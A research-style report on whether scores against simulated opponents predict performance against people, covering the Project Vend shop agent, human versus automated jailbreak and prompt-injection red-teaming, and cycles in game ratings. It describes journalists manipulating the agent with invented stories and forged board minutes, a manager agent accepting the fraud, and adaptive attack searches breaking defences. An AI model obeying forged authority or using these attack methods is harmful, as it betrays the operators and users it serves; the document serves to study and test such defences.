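Some of Claudius's losses were unrelated to hostile customers. When someone offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15 online, it said only that it would keep the request in mind. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) also found that none of the company's agents had made a meaningful profit, even with regular help from staff. The agents struggled with long-term planning and often put pleasing customers ahead of making money.

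The second phase went better, and loss-making weeks largely disappeared. Anthropic switched to Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, and gave the agent customer records, a web browser and a display of what each item had cost. It also required the agent to check prices and delivery times before making an offer, which Anthropic considers one of the most useful changes.

Anthropic also added a second agent, called Seymour Cash, as a manager to enforce discipline. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the manager approved lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused, and it tripled the number of refunds. Anthropic concluded that the manager may have done more harm than good, and noted that both agents ran on the same model and had many of the same blind spots.

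The customers' behavior had also changed by this time, as employees had grown tired of pressing for discounts and moved on to other tricks. The better results came partly from this change, and Anthropic's figures can't separate its effect from that of the new models and tools.

The new tricks often worked. During a vote on the manager's name, one employee claimed without evidence that a whole part of the company supported a particular choice. Claudius believed this, then confused the naming vote with an election and announced that another employee was the new chief executive. Anthropic had to restore the manager.

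### The newsroom trial

As its own staff lost interest, Anthropic looked for new opponents. In mid-November 2025 it lent the system to journalists, as The Wall Street Journal's *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (2025) describes. The trial lasted three weeks, and Claudius started with $1,000.

The first version of Claudius ran on Sonnet 3.7. It firmly refused to buy a PlayStation 5 or sell cigarettes when only a handful of people were in the chat. The newspaper then opened the chat to nearly 70 journalists. One reporter spent more than 140 messages persuading Claudius that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and Claudius announced two hours of free goods. It cut every price to zero after another journalist accused it of breaking an obviously made-up company rule about disclosing someone's identity in the chat and demanded that it stop charging.

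It also bought a PlayStation, a live fish and some wine, and gave them all away. By then it was more than $1,000 in debt, though the newspaper later returned the PlayStation.

The second version used Sonnet 4.5 and the manager agent. For a while it rejected price cuts and special requests. The reporter who had invented the Soviet story then forged a company document saying the business existed to bring fun to the staff, and board minutes saying the board had suspended the manager agent's powers.

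Claudius recognised the minutes as a probable fraud and warned the manager, which at first demanded confirmation from a board member. After the two agents discussed it further, the manager accepted the decision, and everything was free again. The ability to spot forgeries was therefore not enough to protect the shop.

Within the first version, the same model went from firmly refusing requests to giving everything away. More people and more persistent attempts are a likely cause. But the chat history was also growing, and Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that this history had filled the model's context window, the amount of text it can process at once. The trial can't distinguish these explanations because the extra people also wrote most of the extra text.

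### Why the shops aren't directly comparable

It would be easy to set the $11,182 from the simulation beside the newsroom's losses and conclude that people are far tougher customers than programs. Too much else differed between the tests:

| | Vending-Bench, August 2026 | Anthropic's offices, 2025 | Newsroom, late 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude Opus 5, against two rivals | Claude Sonnet 3.7, then 4.0 and 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 3.7, then 4.5 |
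| Other parties | Simulated business, rival models | Employees | Nearly 70 journalists |
| Length | One simulated year | Several months | Three weeks |
| Who approved purchases | The agent | A person | A person, then the agent for orders up to $80 |
| Outcome | $11,182 average balance | Early losses, then few loss-making weeks | Stock given away under both versions |

The newsroom's approval rule is a particular problem because, in the first version, the journalist who ran the trial and wrote the article had to approve each purchase. Under that rule, the PlayStation order needed the approval of someone who was enjoying the chaos. A manager in an ordinary shop would presumably have stopped it. The Wall Street Journal also reports that the model had fewer safeguards than the models Anthropic's customers use.

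Claude Opus 5 is a later model than either of the two used in the newsroom, and it might have resisted the forged minutes. Its simulated bank balance is weak evidence that it would have, because the simulation mainly rewards good ordering, pricing and negotiation. Claudius improved at those in Anthropic's offices but was still easy to fool.

The trials with people were still useful because they produced tactics that a designer might never have put in a simulation. Andon Labs wants to preserve such behavior by turning the operating histories of real cafes, stores and radio stations into repeatable tests, according to *Vending-Bench*, a talk by one of its founders (Petersson, 2026). But a recorded customer can't try a new argument when a better agent refuses the old one, so a person or program still has to invent the customer's next move.

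### A network with no defenders

Some tests leave out human opposition. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*, that both OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. The network had no active defenders, so the result doesn't show how often the models would succeed against a security team trying to detect them and shut them out.

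### What a matched experiment would need

To measure the effect of human opponents, researchers would have to keep the agent and the task the same. Every copy of an agent-run shop would use the same model, instructions, tools, starting balance and spending limit. The researchers would randomly assign each copy to human or simulated customers, and give both groups of customers the same goal, information and amount of time. Someone outside both groups would approve any purchases.

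The experiment should also vary the customers' goals. In half the shops in each group, customers would try to get as much as possible for free, and in the other half they would just want a snack. Journalists in a newsroom differ from a simulation's customers both in being human and in wanting the agent to fail, and only a design with all four combinations of customer type and goal can separate the effects of these two differences.

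Once one journalist had persuaded Claudius to cut its prices to zero, all the others got free goods too, so the 70 journalists were not 70 independent tests. The number of shops therefore matters more than the number of customers, and the trial had one shop for each version of the agent.

Suppose hostile simulated customers can ruin 10% of shops and hostile people can ruin 40%. The researchers would need about 30 shops in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance threshold. With ten people per shop, the human group would need 300 participants. The same number of newsrooms, with 70 people each, would need 2,100.

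The same approach would work for poker. GPT-5.5 could use an unchanged PokerSkill library against GTO Wizard in some sessions and against professionals in others, in random order. At roughly 30 cents a hand, 20,000 hands would cost about $6,000 for the model alone. Provost and colleagues explain that the professionals are the expensive part because they could earn money in high-stakes games instead. The match would also need more hands than the test against GTO Wizard, because that test uses GTO Wizard's known strategy to correct for luck, and nobody has a professional's strategy written down.

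## Automated attacks and human attacks on language-model safeguards

The journalists who emptied Claudius's shop kept changing their approach until something worked. Developers look for such weaknesses before release by red-teaming, or deliberately trying to make a system fail. They mostly test two kinds of attack. A jailbreak gets a model to give its user help that the developer has forbidden. A prompt injection hides instructions in something an agent reads, such as an email or a web page, so that the agent acts against its user's wishes. Both people and programs can attempt these attacks, but programs cost much less.

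In 2024 several defences failed most of the time against people, though they had stopped nearly all automated attacks. The human and automated attackers had worked under different conditions, so the gap may not be due entirely to a difference between humans and machines.

### What an attack success rate counts

The usual measure of a safeguard is the attack success rate, the share of attempted attacks that produce the forbidden result. Like a game program's average score, it depends on which opponents the tester chose. It also depends on what counts as an attempt. Some studies divide successes by tries, while others count a goal as reached if any of several tries worked. A rate per goal rises with the number of tries, just as more players are more likely to find a program's weakness. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an attack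 that works 1% of the time and so has about a 60% chance of working at least once in 90 independent tries.

The same results can look reassuring or alarming, depending on whether successes are counted by attempt or by scenario. In the public competition described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), 0.5% of the attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded, but those successes covered 13 of the 37 scenarios, or 35%.

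Repeating a request can expose a weakness even without a special attack. Llama 2, an older open model, refused all 50 harmful requests that Nguyen's team made in plain words. When the team generated 100 answers to each request, a language-model judge found at least one success for half of the requests.

The measured success rate depends just as much on the choice of judge. One type of attack succeeded 96.0% of the time when a program counted every answer without a refusal phrase as a success, but only 2.7% of the time when a language model checked whether the answers were specific and convincing. It ranked first of eight by the first method and last by the second. On one of the three target models, 31 of the 50 answers merely restated the request.

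Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that two attack success rates are comparable only if they estimate the same kind of quantity and measure it accurately. They liken the usual mistake, comparing rates that estimate different quantities, to judging two medical treatments by three-year survival for one and two-year survival for the other.

### People with half an hour, programs with one message

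In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) tested four defences on 240 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set. Up to three experienced red-teamers worked on each request, one after another, for at most 30 minutes each. They used an ordinary chat window and could send unlimited messages. The six automated attacks were limited to a single turn of conversation, but two of them could read the model's internal values, which the red-teamers could not.

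| Defence | Success rate for people | Best single automated attack | Any of the six automated attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| RR | 51.7% | 5.4% | 8.3% |
| LAT | 75.4% | 5.8% | 10.0% |
| DERTA | 87.9% | 35.0% | 68.3% |
| CYGNET | 70.4% | 0% | 0% |

According to the study's summary, people had success rates above 70% against defences that held automated attacks to single digits. This is true of LAT and CYGNET, but people stayed well below 70% against RR, and automated attacks already did well against DERTA. The 0% automated success rates for CYGNET come from its developers' own tests, which may have used different settings. If we accept them, CYGNET was safer than RR against automated attacks but clearly less safe against people.

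The comparison changes both the attacker and the number of turns. About 92% of people's successful attacks on HarmBench requests took more than one turn, so people limited to one message might have done much worse. People also got more tries, since they could see a refusal and start again. Li and colleagues warn against reading the results as a one-to-one comparison or as proof that human red-teaming is superior.

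### How much the longer conversation adds

One way to separate these causes is to keep the attacker automated and change only the number of turns, as *AutoAdv* (2025) did. Its attacking program succeeded 35% of the time in one turn and 86% within five. We can't tell how much of this increase came from the conversation itself, because five separate one-turn tries would also succeed more often than one. If each try had an independent 35% chance, at least one of the five would succeed 88% of the time. The real figure would be lower, because some requests are harder than others.

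*SEMA-Auto* (2026) points out that counting a success at any turn gives the attacker several chances. It proposes scoring only the last turn, so that long and short attacks each get one chance. *MultiBreak* (2026) allowed one attempt per attack at the same harmful goals and still found that longer conversations exposed more weaknesses. However, a different system wrote the single-message attacks, so they may have been less persuasive. *MT-JailBench* (2026) similarly warns that a higher success rate can come from better prompts, better decisions about what to try next, or more tries.

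The effect of length can also vary greatly between attack categories. *APort Vault* (2026) replayed attacks on an AI agent that authorises payments, both as single messages and as conversations. In one category, unpermitted transfers rose from 1 in 2,184 with single messages to 112 in 2,183 with conversations. In the largest category, they rose from 5 in 18,885 to 13 in 17,666. The big increase came from a single technique, so an overall ratio would misrepresent the rest.

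Security companies have begun to report both kinds of test. Cisco's *proprietary problems* (2026), which covers 15 models, recommends a manual review of any model whose single-turn and multi-turn rates differ by more than 15 percentage points.

*M2S* used a program to turn the successful human-written conversations from Li's study into single messages, keeping their content. These messages succeeded 70.6% to 95.9% of the time, depending on the model, and beat the original conversations by up to 17.5 percentage points. The rates are high partly because every conversation had already worked once. Still, once someone had found an attack, it did not need several turns to work. The conversations may have helped people mainly by showing them what to change.

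### Programs that adapt to the defence

A program can learn from refusals too. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of them. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues chose and adjusted their attacks for each defence, and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

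One of their methods was an automated search, in which a language model rewrote earlier attempts after seeing how the target had responded. The researchers compared it with a fixed attack text on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office and travel tasks for agents. These are some of the success rates:

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed text | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed text | GPT-5 Mini, search |
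|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The fixed text never worked against GPT-5 Mini, so it could not show whether any defence helped. The search showed large differences. It also showed that PIGuard gave Gemini some real protection, but reduced the share of ordinary tasks Gemini completed from 74% to 39%.

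The search had up to 800 tries at each task, so its advantage could come from persistence alone. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *GPT-Red*, a paper from OpenAI. They gave one attacking model the same target and number of tries in two conditions. In one, it made independent attempts, and in the other, it could see earlier results and improve on them. The model succeeded more often in the second condition, and the gap grew with the number of tries, most likely because the model could adapt.

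### People and programs on the same tasks

Nasr and colleagues also ran a contest with more than 500 participants. In 29 scenarios, participants and the automated search attacked the same combinations of model and defence. Every attack was a single piece of text placed where the agent would read it, so neither side benefited from a longer conversation.

At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios, whereas the search succeeded in 20 (69%). But this compares one run of the search with up to several hundred people. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75%, about two scenarios more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. The search might have done considerably better with several independent runs, because its results varied a lot from run to run. The result is therefore stronger evidence of the value of many attackers than of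 the ability of a typical person.

*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) compared automated and manual attacks on security puzzles built around language models. Users who automated at least some of their attempts at a puzzle solved it 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for those who worked by hand. The puzzles were on an online platform run by Dreadnode, where the researchers work.

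Automated sessions averaged about 472 attempts, compared with eight for manual ones. More than half of the cases classed as automated also included manual work, and the people who could write an attacking program were probably more skilled already. But users tended to automate the harder puzzles, which would make automation look worse than it is. The study shows that automation is useful to people who choose it, but the 22-point gap doesn't measure what it would do for everyone else.

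### What public competitions measure

Competitions attract far more attackers than a laboratory can employ. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models. They succeeded more than 62,000 times, about 3.4% of attempts, but that rate includes many failed experiments. On a selected subset of the attacks, which shows what happens once good attacks are available to copy, the success rate approached 100% for most models within ten tries.

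Success rates per attempt also depend on the contest's rules. In the contest that Nasr's team ran, 9.3% of submissions succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Flash without a defence and 23.8% with a defence called PromptGuard. The contest paid $200 for the shortest successful attack in each challenge, so people who had succeeded had a reason to keep submitting shorter versions, each of which could count as another success. The higher rate with PromptGuard therefore does not show that the defence made the model weaker.

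In the competition that Dziemian's team organised, 464 people made about 272,000 attack attempts against 13 models. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. The organisers then replayed 2,679 successful attacks against every model. Claude Opus 4.5 still had the lowest success rate, at 2.5%, but Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 45%, no longer had the highest. The rate was 51% for Amazon's Nova 1 Premier and 53% for Alibaba's Qwen3 VL.

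The replay results depend heavily on which model the attacks had originally beaten. The 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked on each of the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL worked on Claude Opus 4.5. A tester who replayed only attacks that had beaten weak models would therefore conclude that Claude Opus 4.5 was completely safe.

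These attackers had more information than most real ones, since they saw the conversation and knew exactly which action to cause. But Dziemian and colleagues gave them only one turn, so the results don't cover attacks that build up over several turns.

### Automated attackers that beat people

*Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025) cites earlier work reporting that the best language models were already on par with experienced human red-teamers. OpenAI has since trained a red-teaming model, GPT-Red, by self-play against many defending models at once. The training used about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning for OpenAI's recent GPT-5 models.

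Wallace and colleagues tested GPT-Red on scenarios from Dziemian's competition, with GPT-5.1 as the target. GPT-5.5, which wasn't specially trained to attack, roughly matched the human participants when it wrote a single attack without practising on the target. GPT-Red, which could practise, succeeded in far more scenarios than people did. The human figure is an average, and Nasr's team cautions that averages from open contests include many beginners, so the test doesn't show that GPT-Red would beat the best human attackers.

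GPT-Red also attacked a vending-machine business in OpenAI's office, which Andon Labs had modelled on Project Vend. After practising on a simulation, it got the real agent to cut an expensive item's price to 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 to sell for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order. A program can therefore do some of the damage that the journalists did, at least when it is given clear goals and a simulation of the shop to practise on.

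### What each kind of attacker misses

People often fail to find effective attacks that don't look like natural language, according to *Capability-Based Scaling Trends*. They also give up sooner than automated attacks do. One automated session on Dreadnode's platform succeeded on its 614th attempt, and Mulla's team thinks a person would probably have given up after a few dozen. But successful manual attacks took a median of 1.5 minutes, compared with 11.6 for automated ones. Easy puzzles explain part of this difference, because people tend to solve them by hand rather than write a program.

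Automated attacks have weaknesses too. In Li's study, they had particular trouble with harassment requests, which people found easier. They can also learn to exploit flaws in the scoring system instead of defeating the target, as happened in one of Nasr's experiments, so someone has to check their successes by hand. GPT-Red works on scenarios and goals that its developers supply, and OpenAI's researchers acknowledge that people may think of scenarios or classes of attack that it would never generate.

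In Dziemian's competition, one participant used a single idea in 63 nearly identical attacks, which between them worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

### Fixed attacks and adaptive attackers

The evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that most of the gap in Li's study came from testing defences with attacks that could not adapt to them. Automated attackers that do adapt have broken most of the defences they targeted, and on the same tasks automated search did nearly as well as the best individual person. Human attacks also become less effective when testers merely replay them. All the human attacks from Dziemian's competition failed against the newer GPT-5.6, although the automatic check wrongly marked one as a success. When GPT-Red wrote new attacks for the same scenarios, it still succeeded, though less than 4% of the time.

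Human attackers still add variety, as shown by the nine scenarios that only people solved. Nobody has yet run the cleanest comparison, in which skilled people and a strong adaptive program would attack the same defences with equal numbers of tries, turns and independent attempts.

OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on attacks written by GPT-Red, then used GPT-Red to test it. GPT-Red's success rate of less than 4% may therefore understate what a different program, or a person with a new idea, could achieve. In Go, KataGo learned to beat the adversaries it had trained against but still lost to a new one.

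## When a change of opponents makes a score misleading

The scores in the earlier sections came from tests with few human players, and often none. Some of those scores still predicted results against people well, so a change of opponents doesn't always make a score misleading. Whether it does depends on several conditions, most of which a tester can check before any person plays.

### How far a change of shares can move a score

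Sometimes the opponents met in use are the same as in the test and only their shares differ. If results are scored between 0 and 1, there is then a limit to how far the average can move:

change in score ≤ ½ × sum over opponents of |share in use − share in test|

Shares add up to 100%, so any share that some opponents gain must come from others. Half the summed differences is therefore the total share that has moved, and each percentage point moved can change the score by at most one point. *Lecture Note on LCSSX's Lower Bounds for Non-Adaptive Distribution-free Property Testing* (2020) lists the general rule among lemmas that are well known and easy to prove.

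In the worked example from the first section, program A played 90% of the test games and program B played 10%, and the system scored 95% against A and 90% against B. If A and B swap shares, each share changes by 80 percentage points, so the limit on the change in score is also 80 points, but the score falls by only four. The limit is so loose because it allows for a system that always beats A and always loses to B. A tester who has the table of results can get a tighter limit by multiplying the original one by the gap between the best and worst scores. Here the gap is five points, so the tighter limit is 0.8 × 5 = 4 points, which is exactly how far the score falls.

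Now suppose 20% of opponents use a strategy that was absent from the test. A's share drops from 90% to 72%, B's drops from 10% to 8%, and the new strategy's rises from zero to 20%. Half the sum of these changes (18 + 2 + 20) is 20 points. The overall score could be anywhere from 75.6%, if the system always loses to the new strategy, to 95.6%, if it always wins. If everyone uses the new strategy, the limit reaches 100 points, and the score could be anywhere from 0% to 100%. The gap between the best and worst measured scores no longer helps, because the worst score may be against an opponent who isn't in the table.

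Machine-learning researchers use the same measure when a program learns from one kind of data and works on another. In the simplest version, the error rate on the new data is at most the error rate on the old data plus the measured difference between the two kinds of data. *On the Theoretical Equivalence of Several Trade-Off Curves Assessing Statistical Proximity* (2020) calls this bound over-pessimistic, because it allows for errors anywhere, including on the very cases that have become more common. But an opponent who wants to win will look for cases where the program errs, so the pessimism is more reasonable in a competitive game.

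*A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) gives a version that also depends on whether the right answers differ between the two settings. The equivalent in a game is an opponent who keeps their name but plays differently, as Libratus's opponents did from one day to the next. That kind of change can't be detected from a record of who plays and how often.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that making two datasets look alike can't supply answers missing from the old one. It also describes a method in which a program sees new data without the answers and must either predict well or reject the data. A tester can similarly watch how real opponents behave before counting any results. In the March study of τ-bench, people sent very short messages far more often than GPT-4o did. That difference was a good reason to doubt the simulated score, even before anyone knew how often the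 agent succeeded with people.

### The part of a table that ratings can't capture

Even when all the opponents are in the test, a rating can mispredict particular pairings. Balduzzi and colleagues show how to split a table of results into a part that ratings capture and a cyclic part that they can't. The method starts by running the Elo formula backwards to turn each win rate p into a rating lead:

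lead = 400 × log₁₀(p / (1 − p))

A program's rating is its average lead over everyone in the table, counting zero against itself. The difference between two ratings is the part that ratings capture, and whatever remains of the lead is cyclic. Here is an example with three programs:

| Pairing | Win rate of the first program | Lead | Difference in ratings | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 88% | +350 | +100 | +250 |
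| B against C | 88% | +350 | +100 | +250 |
| C against A | 57% | +50 | −200 | +250 |

A leads B by 350 points and trails C by 50, so A's rating is (0 + 350 − 50) / 3 = 100. B's rating is 0 and C's is −100. These ratings make A a 200-point favourite over C, with an expected score of 76%, but A wins only 43% of their games. An ordinary Elo list is fitted to average scores rather than average leads, so it would put neighbouring programs about 75 points apart instead of 100, and A would still be wrongly favoured over C.

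The test for a cyclic part is to add up the leads around the loop from A to B to C and back to A. If ratings fully explain the results, the total is zero. Here it is 350 + 350 + 50 = 750. The total can also differ from zero when there is a clear order of merit, in which case the ratings may predict the right winners but the wrong scores.

Balduzzi and colleagues also propose a multidimensional Elo rating, which gives each player extra numbers to describe the cyclic part. They fitted it to results for eight Go programs, including Zen and the two versions of AlphaGo that formed a cycle with it. Ordinary Elo gave the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings in that cycle, while the new ratings gave the right one in all three. Their forecast win rates were 72%, 98% and 55%, and the actual rates were 70%, 100% and 60%. But the method has to be fitted to existing results, so it can't forecast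 how a program will do against a kind of opponent that has never played.

Ratings also change when someone enters copies of a player. In Balduzzi's example, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each about 99% of the time, so all three are rated zero. Then a second copy of C joins. B now has two opponents it nearly always beats, while A has two it nearly always loses to. B's rating rises by about 200 Elo points and A's falls by about 200. B now appears to be about 400 points stronger than A, although A still beats B 99% of the time.

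*Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Liu, Gemp and colleagues, 2025) found that Elo-based rankings of language models are also sensitive to redundant data. Multidimensional Elo has the same weakness, according to *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory*. Nash averaging is unaffected by copies, but its ratings may depend on only a few of the available tasks. A slight change in the results can also move all of its weight from two players to one.

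Cycles still appear in recent work. In *Alpha-Kitten*, Ananda Kumar (2026) trained programs to play Exploding Kittens, a card game with a lot of luck, and had 50 of them play each other. Among the top 20, 15% of trios formed a cycle, compared with the 25% expected if every match were a coin toss. The programs were close in strength, so luck probably produced some of the cycles, but in 26 of the 190 pairs the lower-rated program won by more than luck would easily explain.

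The top 20 also played two language models, and a program's rank among the trained programs did not predict how well it did against them. The correlations were −0.12 and −0.28, depending on how Ananda Kumar ranked the programs, and with only 20 programs neither is clearly different from zero. The three programs that did best against the language models had finished 16th, 17th and 20th against the other trained programs. They had played more than half of their training games against fixed opponents rather than copies of themselves, which may be why they played better against unfamiliar opponents. Each training method was run with only one random seed, and no people played.

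In *Schedule, Rank, Profile*, Plomecka, Yan and colleagues (2026) give each of 39 language models a single overall rating across ten games on Game Arena. They acknowledge that this assumes each model has one underlying strength, and that the ratings depend on which models take part. At the first release, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were rated less than four points apart, but Opus 5 won all their board-game match-ups except chess, and Sol won at poker and bargaining.

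To save money, Plomecka's team schedules fewer games between models whose order already seems certain. Pairs at least 500 points apart played 15.5% of the maximum number of games, compared with 95.6% for pairs within 40 points. This is sensible if one scale describes every model's strength, but it leaves the fewest games for the pairings where an upset would be the best evidence of a cycle.

### Whether cycles shrink at high skill

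*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) gives a reason to worry less about cycles, in which styles beat one another in circles, among strong players. It describes a game's possible strategies as a spinning top, with skill as the height and the amount of cycling as the width. Beginners and average players can have many styles that form cycles. At the highest skill levels there are only a few styles, and skill decides nearly everything. The top also narrows at the bottom, because few strategies lose to everyone.

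Part of the argument is a proof that very long cycles exist. The proof uses strategies that signal their identities through their early moves. Each one identifies its opponent, looks up the pairing in a prearranged list, and then wins or loses on purpose. The list can contain any pattern of results, including a cycle of any length that the signals allow. Go allows enough signaling for a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies. Nobody would play like this, and Czarnecki and colleagues say that the proof doesn't establish the spinning-top shape.

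They looked for the shape in nine games. For most, they created about 1,000 programs by running standard search methods at different strengths, along with some programs that tried to lose. They then found the equilibrium mix of programs, grouped the programs in it as the top cluster, removed that cluster and repeated the process. A large cluster indicates a lot of cycling. The clusters were largest at middling skill and shrank towards both ends of the skill range.

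Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021) objected in *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* that programs may not play like people. They drew on over a billion games between people on two online servers and found the same shape, with the most cycling around the most common ratings, about 1300 to 1700. *JiangJun* (2023) reports a similar pattern for xiangqi, or Chinese chess. But Sanjaya's team used only game results and players' ratings, so their method would miss a cycle between three individual styles at the same rating.

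The Go result doesn't fit Czarnecki's argument, which, as Wang and colleagues point out, implies that results involving a program as strong as KataGo should mostly follow a single order. Their adversary beat KataGo but lost to amateurs. If we put KataGo, the adversary and one of those amateurs in a table, Czarnecki's method places all three in the top cluster, because each beats one of the others and loses to the third.

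The problem extends beyond KataGo. Wang and colleagues report that Timbers and colleagues trained a similar attacker against a copy of AlphaZero, and that the attacker won 65% of games when the copy searched 800 positions a move. Wang's team estimates that the copy was at least as strong as a top-200 professional.

Czarnecki's test could not have found the attack on KataGo, because it used a 3-by-3 Go board, which has only nine points. The smallest loop fills eight of them and surrounds the ninth, leaving no space for an attacker to surround the loop. The sample also contained no programs trained to beat one particular strong player.

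KataGo may never have been near the top of the spinning top, since a perfect player would not lose this way, and in that case the hypothesis could still be right. But it would be useless to a tester, who would have to rule out such attacks before knowing that the program was strong enough for the hypothesis to apply. Czarnecki and colleagues were aware of part of the problem. They cite the weaknesses that people found in OpenAI Five and suggest that cycles may cause more trouble for training algorithms than for people.

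The evidence supports only the claim that cycles matter less at high skill among players who did not train to beat one particular opponent. We can infer little from it about what happens when someone studies a single system for months.

### Opponents, learning and margins

A tester should also check whether the test opponents behave like people, and whether the system makes wrong assumptions about its opponents. Whether the score is too high or too low depends on what the test gets wrong. Engines giving odds did worse than they could have because they expected perfect replies. Claudico's simplified game left out many of the bets that people make. Most simulated customers are clearer and more forthcoming than real ones, which usually makes an agent's score too high.

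People can also learn the weaknesses of a system that stays the same, which is likely to matter if they can try repeatedly, see what worked and tell each other. Go players did this after KataGo's weakness became known. Tseng and colleagues report that KataGo's developers added more starting positions to its training as online players found new forms of the loop. The share of training games that began from such positions grew to a few tenths of a percent. As people learn, an old score becomes too high unless the developers fix weaknesses as fast as people find them.

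A system that wins by a larger margin in testing can lose to more people and still come out ahead overall. Suppose a system scores s in testing, and a fraction f of its human opponents have found a way to beat it every time. If it still scores s against the rest, its overall score is (1 − f) × s, which stays above 50% as long as f is less than 1 − 1/(2s). A system with a test score of 95% can therefore lose every game to 47% of its opponents and stay above 50%, while a system with a test score of 55% can do so with only 9%. A small margin means that a modest error in the score could change the winner, but it doesn't show whether the score is too high or too low. A large margin doesn't protect a system against an individual who knows how to beat it.

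An average is the wrong figure to use when opponents can choose their strategy and one success does serious harm. Someone protecting a payment system would care more about the 13 scenarios in Dziemian's competition where attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded than about how rarely attacks succeeded overall.

### The cases compared

In the table below, "too high" means the machine results overstated how well the system would do against people. People were missing from most or all of the games or conversations that produced each score, so the table has no column for untested opponents.

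| Case | Cycle found | Wrong model of opponents | People can learn its habits | Small margin | Worst case matters | Machine results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engines, 1990s | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | About 100 points too high by 2000 |
| Chess engines, now | No | No | Yes, but not enough to win | No | No | Right winner, uncertain score |
| Odds chess before 2023 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Too low |
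| Go: KataGo | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | Far too high against people who know the attack |
| Poker: Claudico | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Too high |
| Poker: Libratus | No | No | Yes, but with nightly fixes | Yes | No | Right winner, margin too low |
| Simulated users | Not tested | Yes | Rarely | Varies | Sometimes | Usually too high |
| Shop agents | Not tested | Yes | Yes | Unknown | Yes | Probably too high, but no matched test |
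| Safeguards against fixed attacks | Not tested | Yes | Yes | Varies | Yes | Too high |

Some of these entries are matters of judgement. KataGo chose its moves as if its opponent would choose moves the same way, which could count as a wrong model of the opponent, but its main error was that it evaluated the position incorrectly. The Swedish chess ratings may also have been too high for reasons other than people learning to play against computers.

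Nobody has observed a cycle in poker, but this is weak evidence that none exists, because the same bots and people have not played each other in every combination. People beat Claudico, an improved version of a program that had beaten the other bots. A cycle would require one of those other bots to beat the people.

KataGo and today's chess engines both have huge margins, but only KataGo has lost. One difference is that people spent decades looking for ways to beat chess engines, and developers fixed the weaknesses they found. Nobody had searched for KataGo's weakness in the same way before Wang's team did. A large margin is therefore much more reassuring after capable opponents have tried hard to overcome it.

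### Where machine results deserve trust

Results against machine opponents are most reliable for comparing versions of the same system, as long as the opponents play somewhat like people and the versions differ by a lot. Tests against human-like networks helped Leela's developers choose better odds bots, though the size of the improvement against people was harder to predict. OpenAI Five's overwhelming record against its older version also correctly indicated that the newer version was stronger against people.

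Tests against machine opponents are also useful for finding faults that any opponent would expose. A customer-service agent that calculates refunds wrongly will do so for people as well as for a simulator. A language model that keeps making illegal chess moves will probably make them against anyone.

A ranking is more trustworthy when different methods produce it. The Werewolf results in Game Arena contained no cycles, and Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues found that Elo and two voting-based methods put the models in the same order. This is good evidence that one scale describes those eight models, but it doesn't show where a person would rank on that scale.

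A system's losses to other programs are often more informative than its wins against them. If a program finds a way to beat the system under the normal rules, the system has a weakness, however many other programs it has beaten. But the loss may not show how easily people could exploit that weakness. Pelrine could not make the gift attack work when KataGo used search, and Local Best Response needed a poker bot's complete strategy, which no human opponent has.

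### Predicting the error in advance

A sceptic could object that these conditions can explain any result. If a system does badly against people, someone can always name a kind of opponent missing from the test, and if it does well, they can say the missing opponents didn't matter. The table above can't answer this objection, because all its results came before the list of conditions. The table probably also includes too many failures, since a system that performs about as expected attracts less attention.

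The best way to guard against after-the-fact explanations is to make a prediction before the human test. The tester should write down the expected score against people as a range narrow enough to be wrong, which conditions apply, and whether each one is likely to make the machine score too high or too low. Suppose an agent succeeds with 75% of simulated customers, and a sample of real conversations shows that people give much less information at the start. The tester might predict a success rate of 60% to 70% with people. A result of 76% would then count against the explanation, even if someone later found a different shift that fit the result.

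Predictions like this can be wrong. Czarnecki's hypothesis was specific enough that the Go result counted against it two years later. The Libratus team expected a small edge over the professionals, but the program won by 147 mbb/hand, more than twice its margin over Baby Tartanian8, the best earlier competition bot.

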